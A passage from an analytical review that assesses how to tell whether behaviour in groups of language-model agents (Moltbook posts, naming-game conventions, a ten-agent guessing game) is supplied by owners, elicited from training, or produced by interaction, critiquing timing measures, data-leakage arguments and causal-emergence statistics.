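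That inference is doubtful because talk of "my human", which Li attributes to the platform's instructions, declined more steeply than three of the four supposedly human-seeded topics. The population was also changing, with about 37,000 agents posting for the first time after the initial observation period. The keywords are broad too, since "existence" alone counts as a claim of consciousness and "humans are" counts as hostility to humans.

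Knowing whether a person prompted the first post would still leave most of a phenomenon unexplained. Li found 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness. Even if a person prompted the first, the others could be replies to it, the work of other owners, or something the models tend to write anyway.

The phrase "my human", which agents use in their Moltbook posts, is the clearest example of supplied behaviour. Moltbook gives agents a file called SKILL.md, which includes the suggestion "share something you helped your human with today". Anyone can compare that sentence with the posts without a theory about timing.

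### Whether regular timing measures autonomy

In the first version of the paper, Li reported that the timing signal agreed with independent evidence from content and ownership. In the second version, which uses more data, Li finds no significant association between the signal and either kind of evidence, and acknowledges having no posts whose origin is known. The validation therefore rests mainly on the outage.

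A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, by Li's count. That fits the start date in the paper's introduction, 1 February, but the methods section gives 31 January, which would make the outage about 68 hours. Li reports that 87.7% of agents posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li explains a jump in the autonomous share after the restart by saying that heartbeat-driven agents returned first. These accounts contradict each other, so they can't both confirm that timing measures human influence. The restart also invalidated every agent's login token, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so a quick return may show only that the owner was paying attention.

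The outage may also have distorted the measure. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it, would have eighteen gaps of four hours and one of at least 44. Its coefficient would be about 1.5, which would put it in the human-influenced class. Li reports removing gaps shorter than one second but does not mention removing the outage. If the outage stayed in, many returning agents would look irregular whatever their owners did.

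The heartbeat doesn't guarantee regular posts either, because an agent can wake up and decide to write nothing. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts half the time without any human intervention scores 0.71 and falls in the middle class.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and attribute activity that people have scripted to autonomous agents. Li identifies four accounts that produced 32% of the comments in the initial period. When they commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds, and Li treats this precision as evidence of a bot farm under human control. Three of those accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in *Agents in the Wild*, all of them about agents' awakening or autonomy.

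The two papers also disagree about a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. Li describes a cluster of posts about minting (creating) CLAW as 64% autonomous. *Agents in the Wild* identifies CLAW minting as the platform's largest coordinated operation, with the same message posted 2,411 times under 136 names. One would expect posts from such a campaign to be regularly timed.

Activity that follows human working hours is also ambiguous evidence. *Agents in the Wild* reports that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and infers that people run most agents interactively. But an unattended agent on a laptop would produce a similar pattern if the owner closed the laptop at night.

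### The owner's undisclosed prompt

The timing of a post is at best evidence of what triggered it, and little evidence of where its content came from. An owner might write "You are a prophet; found a religion" in an agent's configuration and then leave it alone for two weeks. If the agent posts on every heartbeat, Li's measure would class it as autonomous, and an observer who counts religious posts would conclude that the religion arose spontaneously. Another owner might type "post something" at irregular times and let the agent choose the topic. Li's measure would class her agent as human-influenced, although she supplied none of the content.

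Such configuration is normal on Moltbook. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality, posting rules and patterns of engagement. They also set the agent's regular schedule, in a file called HEARTBEAT.md.

Owners of regular agents may also intervene. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners of regularly active agents, using a different criterion for regularity from Li's. Fifty had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. These figures may not hold for Moltbook as a whole, because the survey covered only agents with relatively distinctive output and fewer than one in five of the owners contacted gave a valid response. Moltbook doesn't record whether owners drafted or edited posts.

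One of the owners interviewed, an artist, had given his agent material on theology, sects, slug biology and an invented pseudo-religion. He was still surprised by themes that he had "never explicitly told it". Someone who saw only the agent's posts might report that an AI had invented a religion. If they also had the owner's material, they could credit him with the religious subject matter and ask where the unexpected themes came from.

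Because the prompt is undisclosed, *Agents in the Wild* can't establish that the institutions were spontaneous, and Li can't establish that agents with regular timing chose their own subjects, or say what people contributed to those with irregular timing. For most of Moltbook's famous episodes, the evidence neither shows nor rules out that designers or users supplied the behaviour. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) handles this well by asking readers to treat its findings as patterns on the platform rather than clear evidence about independent agents.

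Publishing the configuration files would help, but a single copy of each might not be enough. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that agents with write permission can edit SOUL.md, the file that defines their personality. If that file contains a line about founding a religion, either the owner or the agent could have written it. Only a dated history of the file, with the author of each change, would show who wrote it and when.

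## Elicited behaviour: what a situation draws out of a trained model

A complete history of an agent's configuration files would show what people wrote for it, but not what its model could already produce. The artist on Moltbook supplied theology and slug biology, but the themes that surprised him may have come from the model's training text, which contains far more theology than he could have supplied.

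That text also contains price lists, auction reports, statutes and the minutes of village councils. A model that has learned to continue such documents can also continue a situation that resembles the start of one. If a prompt describes several traders with different goods, haggling is a likely continuation, even if nobody asks for a market. Haggling may not even require other agents, because a single agent could write much the same offers in reply to an invented trader.

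It is hard to rule out that a model learned a behaviour from its training data. *Position* (2023), a paper on weakly supported claims about language models, discusses a definition of emergent properties as those a model did not learn from its data. To prove emergence in this sense, a researcher would have to show that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the model's output. According to the paper, no property is known to meet this standard. Developers often keep part of the data private, so outsiders can't search that part.

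### Recall, social scripts and later training

"It came from the training" covers at least three different cases. Each could produce the rota at the water tank:

- **Recalling a known experiment.** The tank resembles textbook problems about shared resources. An agent may recognise the problem and give the textbook answer.
- **Following a general social script.** The agent need not have any particular study to draw on. Thousands of descriptions of flatmates sharing the cleaning would be enough.
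- **Applying a tendency that later training reinforced.** If feedback on the model's responses favoured considerate answers, an agent may leave water for others out of habit.

Researchers cannot tell these cases apart using only the record of who drew water, but they can with some changes to the experiment. Disguising the scenario well should weaken recall but leave a general script intact. Running the same test on the model as it was before the later training would show whether that training was necessary for the behaviour.

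### The naming game

The most detailed dispute about elicited behaviour concerns an experiment in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The experiment tested whether a group of agents can settle on a shared name when nobody coordinates them.

The study used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. At each step, the software picks two agents at random from a population that usually has 24. Each agent chooses a letter from a pool of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows each agent its last five interactions, including its own choices, its partners' choices and the payoffs. It describes a game between two players and never mentions a population, so the agents have an incentive to match their current partner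 but none to bring about general agreement.

The software also shuffles the list of letters for every agent at every step so that agents can't coordinate by picking whichever letter comes first. When Bin Tareaf (2026) replaced a fixed list with shuffled ones in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, seven of eight models still converged in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

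Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, with every agent in a population running on the same model. Populations reached consensus with all four models, and populations of up to 200 agents also did so.

They then asked which letters won, and measured two kinds of bias:

- *Individual bias* is an agent's preference in its first interaction, when its memory is empty. They collected many first choices and tested whether the frequencies differed from an even split.
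- *Collective bias* is a tendency of whole populations to settle on one letter more often than on others. They ran populations to consensus, usually 40 times, and counted the winners.

When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly chose A, and populations always converged on it. That convention is elicited, since most agents would have chosen A without interacting.

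When the pool contained only Q and M, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference in its first choice, yet populations of every model favoured one of the two letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues tracked the choices of Llama 3.1 agents, which chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third.

The shift comes from how the model responds to particular histories. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M and then Q, chose M next 84.8% of the time. If we swap the two letters throughout that history, an agent with no bias toward either letter should choose Q 84.8% of the time, but Llama 3.1 chose it 45.1% of the time.

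So the claim that collective bias can arise without individual bias is true only if individual bias means a preference an agent has when its memory is empty. The lopsided response to memories is a property of the single model, and a researcher could find it by giving a lone agent invented histories. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) takes this approach much further by replacing live models with tables, extracted from four models, that list the probability of each choice given each possible memory. Populations built from these tables closely reproduce the direct simulations. Interaction still matters, because researchers must simulate who meets whom to find out which memories arise.

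In their last tests, Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started on their weaker letter abandoned it without any added agents.

### The data-leakage argument

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that what looks like a spontaneous convention has a more ordinary explanation. One of their objections is that, after a match, the code cuts an agent's list of candidate words down to the matched one, which makes further matches more likely.

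Their main objection is data leakage, meaning that the model's training data already contained the material on which researchers are testing it. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. The training data probably include the scientific literature on games of this kind.
2. The models recognise the prompt as such a game.
3. They know that the best move after a success is to repeat it.
4. They know that such games end with everyone making the same choice.
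5. Agents that merely act out this knowledge would leave the same record as agents that form a convention of their own.

If all five hold, the record can't show that a convention emerged spontaneously.

To support the middle three, Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's description to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models recognised it as a coordination game, in which players benefit from making the same choice, and named the best move. They were less reliable at predicting the convergence, though many did so correctly.

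In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule that shortens the word list as part of the standard game. That justifies including the rule but doesn't show that it had no effect on the result. Their original data are more helpful. Llama 3.1 with one success in its memory still chose the other letter between 0.3% and 1% of the time, so nothing forced it to repeat itself in those tests. Neither side reports the obvious ablation, a full run with the rule switched off.

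The first premise of the leakage argument is hard to doubt, and Flint Ashery and colleagues do not contest it in their reply. The second holds only in a limited form, because the models recognised a coordination game between *two* players. When the researchers asked several models whether they faced one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent.

This undermines the fourth premise. A model that treats the game as having two players and predicts "global" convergence has predicted only that those two will agree, not that 24 will. The models might still have inferred during the game that their partners were changing. Some human participants in earlier naming games did so, according to the reply, but nobody has yet shown that the models do.

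The third premise also holds. The reply accepts that repeating a success is a natural inference from the prompt, and Llama 3.1 did so 99.4% of the time after a first success. But knowing to repeat a success doesn't explain the consensus. As the reply points out, if every agent always repeated its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would stay divided.

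A more flexible rule doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that every agent repeats its letter after a success and copies its partner's letter after a failure. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, they fail and swap letters, so the number of agents on each letter never changes. Llama 3.1 follows this rule most of the time, so much of any shift towards one letter must come from its departures from the rule, which a textbook on coordination games is unlikely to describe.

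The remaining premise, the fifth, gives the paper its title. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that agents following a script that leads to a predetermined letter would ignore a committed minority. That seems right, but it rules out only a very rigid script, because an agent with ordinary knowledge of coordination would also switch letters once its partners stopped matching its choice.

Llama 3.1's spontaneous switch is better evidence because it is hard to explain as recall of known results. The agents abandoned a working convention even though they remembered only successes and the textbook advice is to keep a convention that works. The switch could still come from a quirk in the model's parameters, which would make it elicited in a different way. That quirk need not come from later training, because a strong bias also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning. Flint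 Ashery and colleagues tested that version with two random strings between which it had no initial preference, and the bias appeared by the second interaction.

The objection holds for individual agents, because how an agent responds to a given history comes from training and is therefore elicited. It is mostly wrong about the group. The 24 agents could not have learned from any published experiment whether to settle on Q or M, and agents with empty memories split about evenly between the two, so the agreement depends on interaction.

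Barrie and Törnberg's argument is stronger when a simulation reproduces a *specific* known outcome and its researchers present this as evidence about people, because recognition would then be a serious problem. They note that recognition affects people too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the theoretically predicted outcome in coordination games.

### How often models recognise the experiment

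*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examines this problem across the field. Its name comes from the initials of six principles for simulations of human collective behaviour. The September 2026 version applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers. The percentages below exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or ways of thinking | 85.4% |
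| Interaction | Agents react to what others do, not to statistics the researcher provides | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

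Only 14 of the 576 studies satisfied all six principles. Minimal-Control mainly concerns supplied behaviour, while Unawareness bears most directly on recall. To test Unawareness, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer the study's purpose. The models were right in 65.2% of cases overall, about 95% for bargaining experiments such as the ultimatum game, and 25% for open-ended agent societies, though that last category contains only ten studies.

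An earlier pilot with older models gave an average of 50.8%, and the paper concludes that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. That may well be true, but the two figures come from experiments that also differed in size, with 39 papers in the pilot and 350 in the later audit.

The steering figure is less certain. Overall, the same six models flagged 50.6% of prompts as steering agents too much, but one model flagged 72% and another 27%. They agreed only moderately with human judges on a small sample, partly because they tended to treat ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

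The researchers also reran five published simulations after removing the features that violated the principles.

| Simulation | Main change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% of agents |
| Friends and enemies | Replaced relationship labels with conversation | "Balanced" trios fell from 61% to 34% |
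| Passing on a message | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The meaning drifted faster |
| Following the majority | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Less herd behaviour |
| Growth of a friendship network | Hid how many friends each agent had | No clear difference |

*The PIMMUR Principles* says that the reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse". These five results show smaller changes. A third of the agents still believed the fake news, and a few agents in the friendship network still had far more friends than the rest.

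The simulation of friends and enemies offers the clearest evidence of recall. It tests the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that people prefer balanced relationships, such as being friends with their enemy's enemy. In the original set-up, the agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. This is better evidence than a correct answer to a recognition question because it shows the agents using the knowledge while making their choices.

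Even so, recall may not account for the whole fall from 61% to 34%. The rerun hid the labels that marked friends and enemies, which made the theory harder to recognise but also removed information that an agent needs to balance its relationships. A version that disguised the theory but kept this information would separate the two effects.

In the rerun, agents were friendlier and tried to keep their existing ties. An agent that befriended two agents who were enemies of each other typically remarked on the awkwardness and stayed friends with both. The paper treats this behaviour as closer to what the models do by themselves. It could equally be a tendency that later training reinforced, and the paper reports no comparison with models that lack that training.

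### Agents that inherit no human language

Researchers can avoid inherited scripts by using agents that never learned from human text. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small agents from scratch. Each agent could observe only its own state but needed to know its partner's to succeed at a shared task. The agents could exchange seven initially meaningless tokens, and they learned to use them through trial and reward.

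The agents learned to send messages about their own state and to notice when an echo of their message differed from what they had meant to send. If an agent built on a language model wrote "I sent the wrong word", it might just be repeating a common English phrase. These agents had no such phrase to repeat, so the researchers could attribute the behaviour to the task and the environment.

But removing human language doesn't remove human influence. Wu and Xiao describe their agents' exposure to human influence as "minimal rather than no", because people still designed the environment, the agents and the reward. People also supplied the channel that returned the echo. One control tested what the agents had learned from the echo by replacing it with a token that the same agent had sent in a different episode. This kept the general statistics of the channel but broke the link between the echo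 and the current message.

The method has two other drawbacks. Researchers have to decipher the tokens, which gets harder as the world becomes more complex, and the findings don't transfer easily to agents built on language models. If agents without human language invented a rota, this would show that a rota doesn't require inherited scripts, but the six agents at the tank might still have used them.

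### Tests for elicited behaviour

Most researchers want to study language models, so they need tests that work despite the training text. Four such tests are common, but none is conclusive on its own.

**Unfamiliar tasks** make recall less likely. New wording is not enough, because leakage can survive paraphrase and translation, as *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) notes. The study *soft contamination* searched the training text of the open model Olmo 3 and found equivalents for 76% of the problems in one programming test and all the problems in another. Unfamiliar content may help more. According to *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier naming experiment described its objects in words, using properties such as colour and shape, so the models already had a vocabulary for them.

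A cleverer approach keeps the familiar task but changes the payoffs, so that a model relying on recall earns fewer points. Bin Tareaf used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, yet people still tend to reject offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's version, a player who rejects gets 40 points. An agent that follows the payoffs should therefore reject an offer of 33 or 37 points, while one that follows the human pattern would accept it.

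Only one of the twelve models set its threshold where the payoffs required, and it was the only one trained specifically for reasoning. Another, Qwen3-32B, began to reject offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as expected if it was recalling the human result. A third accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40. This behaviour fits neither recall of the human result nor a sensible response to the payoffs, so failing this test does not prove that a model is remembering an experiment. All twelve models ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

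**Neutral wording** removes hints about the expected behaviour. If the behaviour persists, those hints weren't necessary to produce it. But a model can still recognise a neutrally worded ultimatum game from its rules. No wording is completely neutral, since a model's response to even a bare description reflects its training. Formatting changes that carry no information can also shift the results.

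Testing **different models** helps show whether a pattern depends on one model's quirks. In the naming game, the critical minority ranged from 2% to 67% across models, which suggests that its size does depend on the model. Agreement between models is harder to interpret because developers train them on much of the same text. Differences can also mislead, because one model may outperform another if its training included more relevant tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that developers increasingly use knowledge of evaluation tasks during training.

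The most informative comparison would use models with known gaps in their training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests models such as Talkie-13B and Ranke-4B, which were trained only on historical text that should contain no descriptions of later experiments. If such a model still produced the published result, it could not be recalling the experiment, but it could be following a general script learned from old books, which are full of markets, religions and constitutions.

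**Single-agent probes** test an agent outside the group. A researcher can ask the agent whether it recognises the task, or run it alone as a baseline. An agent that recognises the task may not use what it knows. If it behaves differently alone, the researcher may not have given it an interaction history that draws out the behaviour seen in the group.

In the naming game, there are many possible histories to try. With two letters, an interaction has four possible outcomes, so a memory of five interactions has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible contents. With ten letters, there are 100⁵, or ten billion. Only some of these will occur in a real population, and the researcher has to let the agents interact to find out which.

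## Behaviour produced by interaction between agents

The label "interaction-produced" requires evidence that a pattern would not have appeared without contact between the agents. Many reports show only that agents in contact ended up behaving alike, without comparing them to agents that had no contact.

### Why similar behaviour is not enough

Suppose a model asked to name a village answers "Willowbrook" nine times out of ten. Two copies that have never exchanged a message will both answer "Willowbrook" 81% of the time, and a town of thirty copies will look nearly unanimous before any of them communicate.

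A shared model is only one of the things that can make agents alike without contact.

| What the agents share | Similar behaviour it can produce | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Most agents choose the same name | Run each agent alone, or add agents on other models |
| Instructions | Agents use the same phrase, as with "my human" on Moltbook | Reword the instructions for half of them |
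| Outside input | Every agent discusses an election on the same morning | Give different agents news from different days |
| A schedule | Posts arrive in bursts that resemble a campaign | Stagger the times at which agents wake |
| Random numbers | Agents make the same "random" choice | Give each agent its own random seed |

Each of these is a *common cause*, something that affects all the agents while none of them affects another. If a researcher changed what one agent did, the others would carry on as before, whereas at least one of them would respond if the agents were interacting.

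The order of two posts doesn't show whether one agent influenced the other. If an agent on Moltbook uses a phrase three hours after another agent used it, the second agent may have read the phrase there, or it may have been scheduled to run at that time and written what its model tends to write.

### Mutual information and the group's own future

One statistical approach to group behaviour relies on *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y,

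I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If Y is a copy of a fair toss X, the mutual information is 1 bit. If X and Y are separate tosses, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y) for every pair, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the sum.

Mutual information is different from agreement, but it does not prove contact between agents either. The two copies that favour "Willowbrook" agree but have no mutual information, because an observer who knows the model's habits learns nothing about one copy's answer from the other's. Two agents that read the same changing news feed do have mutual information, even without contact. Pooling data from towns that run on different models also produces it, because each town has its own favourite name.

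Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, ask a different question: does the group as a whole carry information about its own future that its members don't carry separately? Their criterion is

Ψ = I(V_t; V_t′) − Σ_j I(X_t^j; V_t′).

Here V describes the group, X^j is the state of agent j, and t′ is later than t. The first term measures how well the group variable predicts its own later value, and the sum adds up how well each agent's state predicts that value. In this theory, the group variable is called causally emergent if Ψ is above zero, meaning that it has predictive power beyond that of the individual parts.

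Two agents, A and B, can illustrate this. Each day, each agent either draws water (1) or waits (0). Their joint parity, V, is even if both do the same thing and odd if exactly one draws. On the first day, all four combinations of actions are equally likely. After that, V stays the same, and chance determines which of the two combinations with that parity occurs each day.

| Today | Tomorrow, with equal chances |
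|---|---|
| Both draw, or both wait | Both draw, or both wait |
| Only A draws, or only B draws | Only A draws, or only B draws |

Over many such runs, today's parity settles tomorrow's, so the first term is 1 bit. A's action alone is useless for predicting it. If A draws today, B is as likely to be drawing as waiting, so tomorrow's parity is as likely to be even as odd. A contributes 0 bits, and so does B:

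Ψ = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit.

This is the limiting case of an example in which Rosas and colleagues let the parity persist with a certain probability. If that probability were 90%, the score for two agents would be about 0.53 bits.

### What a positive score leaves open

A designer could make two agents keep their parity by writing a script that tosses a coin every night and, on heads, makes each agent switch from drawing to waiting or the reverse. Alternatively, A could act at random while B watches A and then does whatever preserves yesterday's parity.

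Both arrangements produce the same statistics and the same score of 1 bit. Under the script, the agents never affect each other. The coin is a common cause of their behaviour, and the designer supplied the rule. In the other arrangement, B responds to A, though possibly because of an instruction in its prompt. A high score therefore does not rule out a common cause or behaviour supplied by the designer. Rosas and colleagues say that the elements in their own parity example do not interact.

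A researcher can test whether B is following a script or responding to A by making A wait on a given day. If B is following a script, its behaviour will not change. If B is responding to A, it will do something different about half the time.

The criterion for "causal emergence" measures prediction when it is applied to passive records, so the word "causal" is easy to misread. According to Rosas and colleagues, prediction and intervention give similar results when a researcher has measured all the relevant variables, but can differ radically when an interacting variable is missing. A relevant variable is nearly always missing in studies of language-model agents, because an agent's state includes its whole context and memory, while researchers often record only its latest action.

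The criterion also requires that, apart from noise, the agents' states at a given moment determine V at that moment. This condition is easy to violate. The level of the water tank violates it if the recorded states are today's draws, because the level also depends on all earlier draws. Today's level predicts tomorrow's quite well, and one agent's draw adds little, so the score would be positive even if every agent drew at random.

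### Why a low score proves little

A positive Ψ is sufficient for causal emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it, but not necessary, because Ψ subtracts the same information about the group's future once for each agent that carries it.

Conventions are an extreme case, because they may depend entirely on interaction and still get a very low Ψ. Suppose that 24 agents have settled on a letter, as in the naming game, and that each of two letters wins in half of the runs. The winning letter predicts its own future perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. But each agent's own letter predicts it just as well, so 1 bit is subtracted for every agent, and Ψ = 1 − 24 = −23 bits.

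Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* by adding the shared information back. The simplest version adds n − 1 times the information shared by all n parts. They tested it on ten simulated birds, with the flock's centre of mass as V. When the birds did not avoid one another and circled in a rigid formation, the original score averaged −1.39 and the corrected one 0.66. For six schools of ten real fish, the correction raised the average from about zero to 0.98.

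To apply the correction, researchers must choose among several definitions of shared information. Adding further correction terms reversed the ranking of the simulated flocks, so that the rigid one scored highest. The naming game would still not meet the criterion after the correction. Adding back 23 bits raises its score from −23 to exactly 0, because each agent has all the information about the winning letter. The criterion detects information that agents hold only jointly, so it is better suited to a division of labour than to a shared convention.

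Erik Hoel and others take a rival approach, testing whether a coarse description of a system has stronger causal relationships than a detailed one, which they call causal emergence. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) examine more than a dozen measures of causation and argue that this emergence appears across them. But the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* explains that Hoel's original measure needs a coarse description to start from and treats all possible inputs as equally likely. Nobody could put a group of language-model agents into all its possible states, since those include every text the agents might have read. A strong causal relationship at the group level also wouldn't show whether a designer had written it into the system.

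Statistical physics does not yet offer a competing test. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, study one agent at a time. In one example, the agent chooses which of eight safety tests to run next. They sampled its choice 4,096 times from each starting point after every round of further training. Over eight rounds, the choices came to resemble movement downhill on a single landscape, which is what "potential" means here. Training alone can evidently produce this kind of order, so finding it in a group's records would not show that the agents had affected one another.

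### A guessing game for ten agents

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl applied the criterion to agents playing a guessing game. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After every round, all the agents receive feedback on whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't exchange messages or see one another's guesses, and aren't told how many players there are.

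The agents still affect one another, because each guess changes the total and therefore the feedback that everyone receives. The game is hard for agents that reason alike. If the target is 73, ten guesses of 7 make 70 and ten guesses of 8 make 80, so identical agents alternate between totals that are too low and too high. They could win if three of them said 8 and the other seven said 7.

Riedl ran 600 groups on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 in each of three randomised conditions:

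- **Plain:** the agents receive the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** each agent also receives a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** the agents have personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

The group variable V was the total minus the target. An agent's state was the distance between its guess and an equal share of the target. Riedl sorted each variable's values into two bins because the games were short and small samples tend to inflate estimates of mutual information.

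A raw score above zero means little for the same reason, so Riedl compared the scores with null models. One shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round, which preserves the total but removes any lasting difference between agents. Another shuffles short blocks of rounds. The main text says this disrupts the alignment between agents while preserving each agent's own dynamics, but according to the appendix, the blocks move for all agents together. That would keep the agents aligned within each round and scramble each agent's own sequence. A score that beats this null model would then show that the order of rounds matters, but not necessarily that the agents adapted to one another.

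The table gives three of the main results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. "Pair synergy" is information about two agents' joint future that neither agent carries alone.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ above the null model (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
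| Trios of agents predict the group's next error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The tiny p-values for Ψ describe the groups collectively. Only about 3.5% of individual groups exceeded the null model at the usual 5% threshold, no more than expected by chance. The combined result can still be significant if many groups lie slightly above the null model. After Riedl removed time trends, the median score was 0.07 above the null model, and at least a quarter of the groups were below it. This supports a claim about the average group, but it is rarely enough to show that a particular group was more than a collection of individuals.

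The last row shows the clearest difference between conditions. With the theory-of-mind prompt, the current guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error. The best pair's guesses predicted it about as well, so there is no sign of predictive information available only from all three agents together. Agents in this condition also differed more consistently from one another. For example, one agent might always guess a little higher than the others. Riedl concludes that the prompt turned loose collections of agents into groups with stable, complementary roles.

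Because Riedl assigned the conditions at random, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the prompts. But in the theory-of-mind prompt, Riedl also asked agents to consider the roles others might be playing and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Riedl therefore supplied the aim of complementing one another, but left the agents to decide who guessed high and who guessed low.

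The roles did not clearly help either, as success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Pair synergy did not predict success on its own, but it did in combination with redundancy, the information that agents share.

### How well the results hold up

The software sends every agent the sign of the group's error, so some self-prediction is built into the game. If the total is too high, most agents will go lower. To account for this, Riedl also used a baseline of simple programs that each follow the midpoint strategy without coordinating. With two bins, Ψ for the 600 groups together remained above zero after this correction.

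Pair synergy was less stable. When Riedl repeated the analysis with three bins and removed linear time trends, synergy was significant in the Plain and Persona conditions but not in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.99). When he instead corrected for the midpoint programs, synergy was significant only in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the second correction because it excludes agents that merely follow the feedback. This is a good reason, but which groups appear to coordinate still depends on the choice of baseline.

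Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition on each of four other models. Combined tests showed pair synergy with all four. For Ψ, the combined test was significant with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3, but not with Gemini 2.0 Flash or the small Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini's Persona and theory-of-mind groups did pass a separate test of whether the typical score exceeded the null model. Groups using Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14% of their games in any condition, compared with 51% to 75% for the other three models.

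All three conditions leave the feedback loop intact, so none of them directly tests whether the coordination depends on contact. A direct test could give all ten agents the same feedback, recorded from another group's game. The agents would still have a common input, but their guesses would no longer affect one another. Any coordination that remained would have to come from the prompt, the model or the shared feedback.

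### Training and social context as joint causes

In the games with Qwen3, some agents learned that 8 was too low and then that 9 was too high. They got stuck rereading the instructions instead of concluding that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl reduced the problem by adding an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it.

A lone player looking for a fixed number would never receive such contradictory feedback, so the contradiction arose from interaction between the agents. But looping is a known weakness of models that reason at length, and a lone Qwen3 agent might also loop if an experimenter gave it the same feedback. It is therefore hard to say whether the failure comes from the model or the group.

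Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, expect behaviour produced by interaction to be the normal case. They draw on the interactionist side of an old debate in psychology, which holds that people's behaviour depends on both their stable traits and their situations. Language-model agents similarly enter a group with knowledge and values from training, then adapt to what they read there. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that neither the individual agents nor their environment, studied in isolation, can fully explain what the group does.

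This position suggests an objection to the label "interaction-produced": if training and social context produce a behaviour together, nobody can say what share each contributed. Invented figures for the looping illustrate the problem.

| Model | Agents that loop when alone | Agents that loop in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |

Taking the Qwen3 agents out of the group removes all 40 points, and so does replacing them with GPT-4.1 agents. If each factor's share were the amount of the effect that disappears without it, the two shares would add up to 80 points, twice the total effect.

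The objection is right about shares, but the label doesn't depend on them. Contact raises looping by 40 points among Qwen3 agents and has no effect on it among GPT-4.1 agents, and a researcher could measure both results. The example does rule out general statements, such as "contact causes looping", that don't name the model. The looping may also need two labels, because the contradictory feedback is interaction-produced, while the response to it may be elicited.

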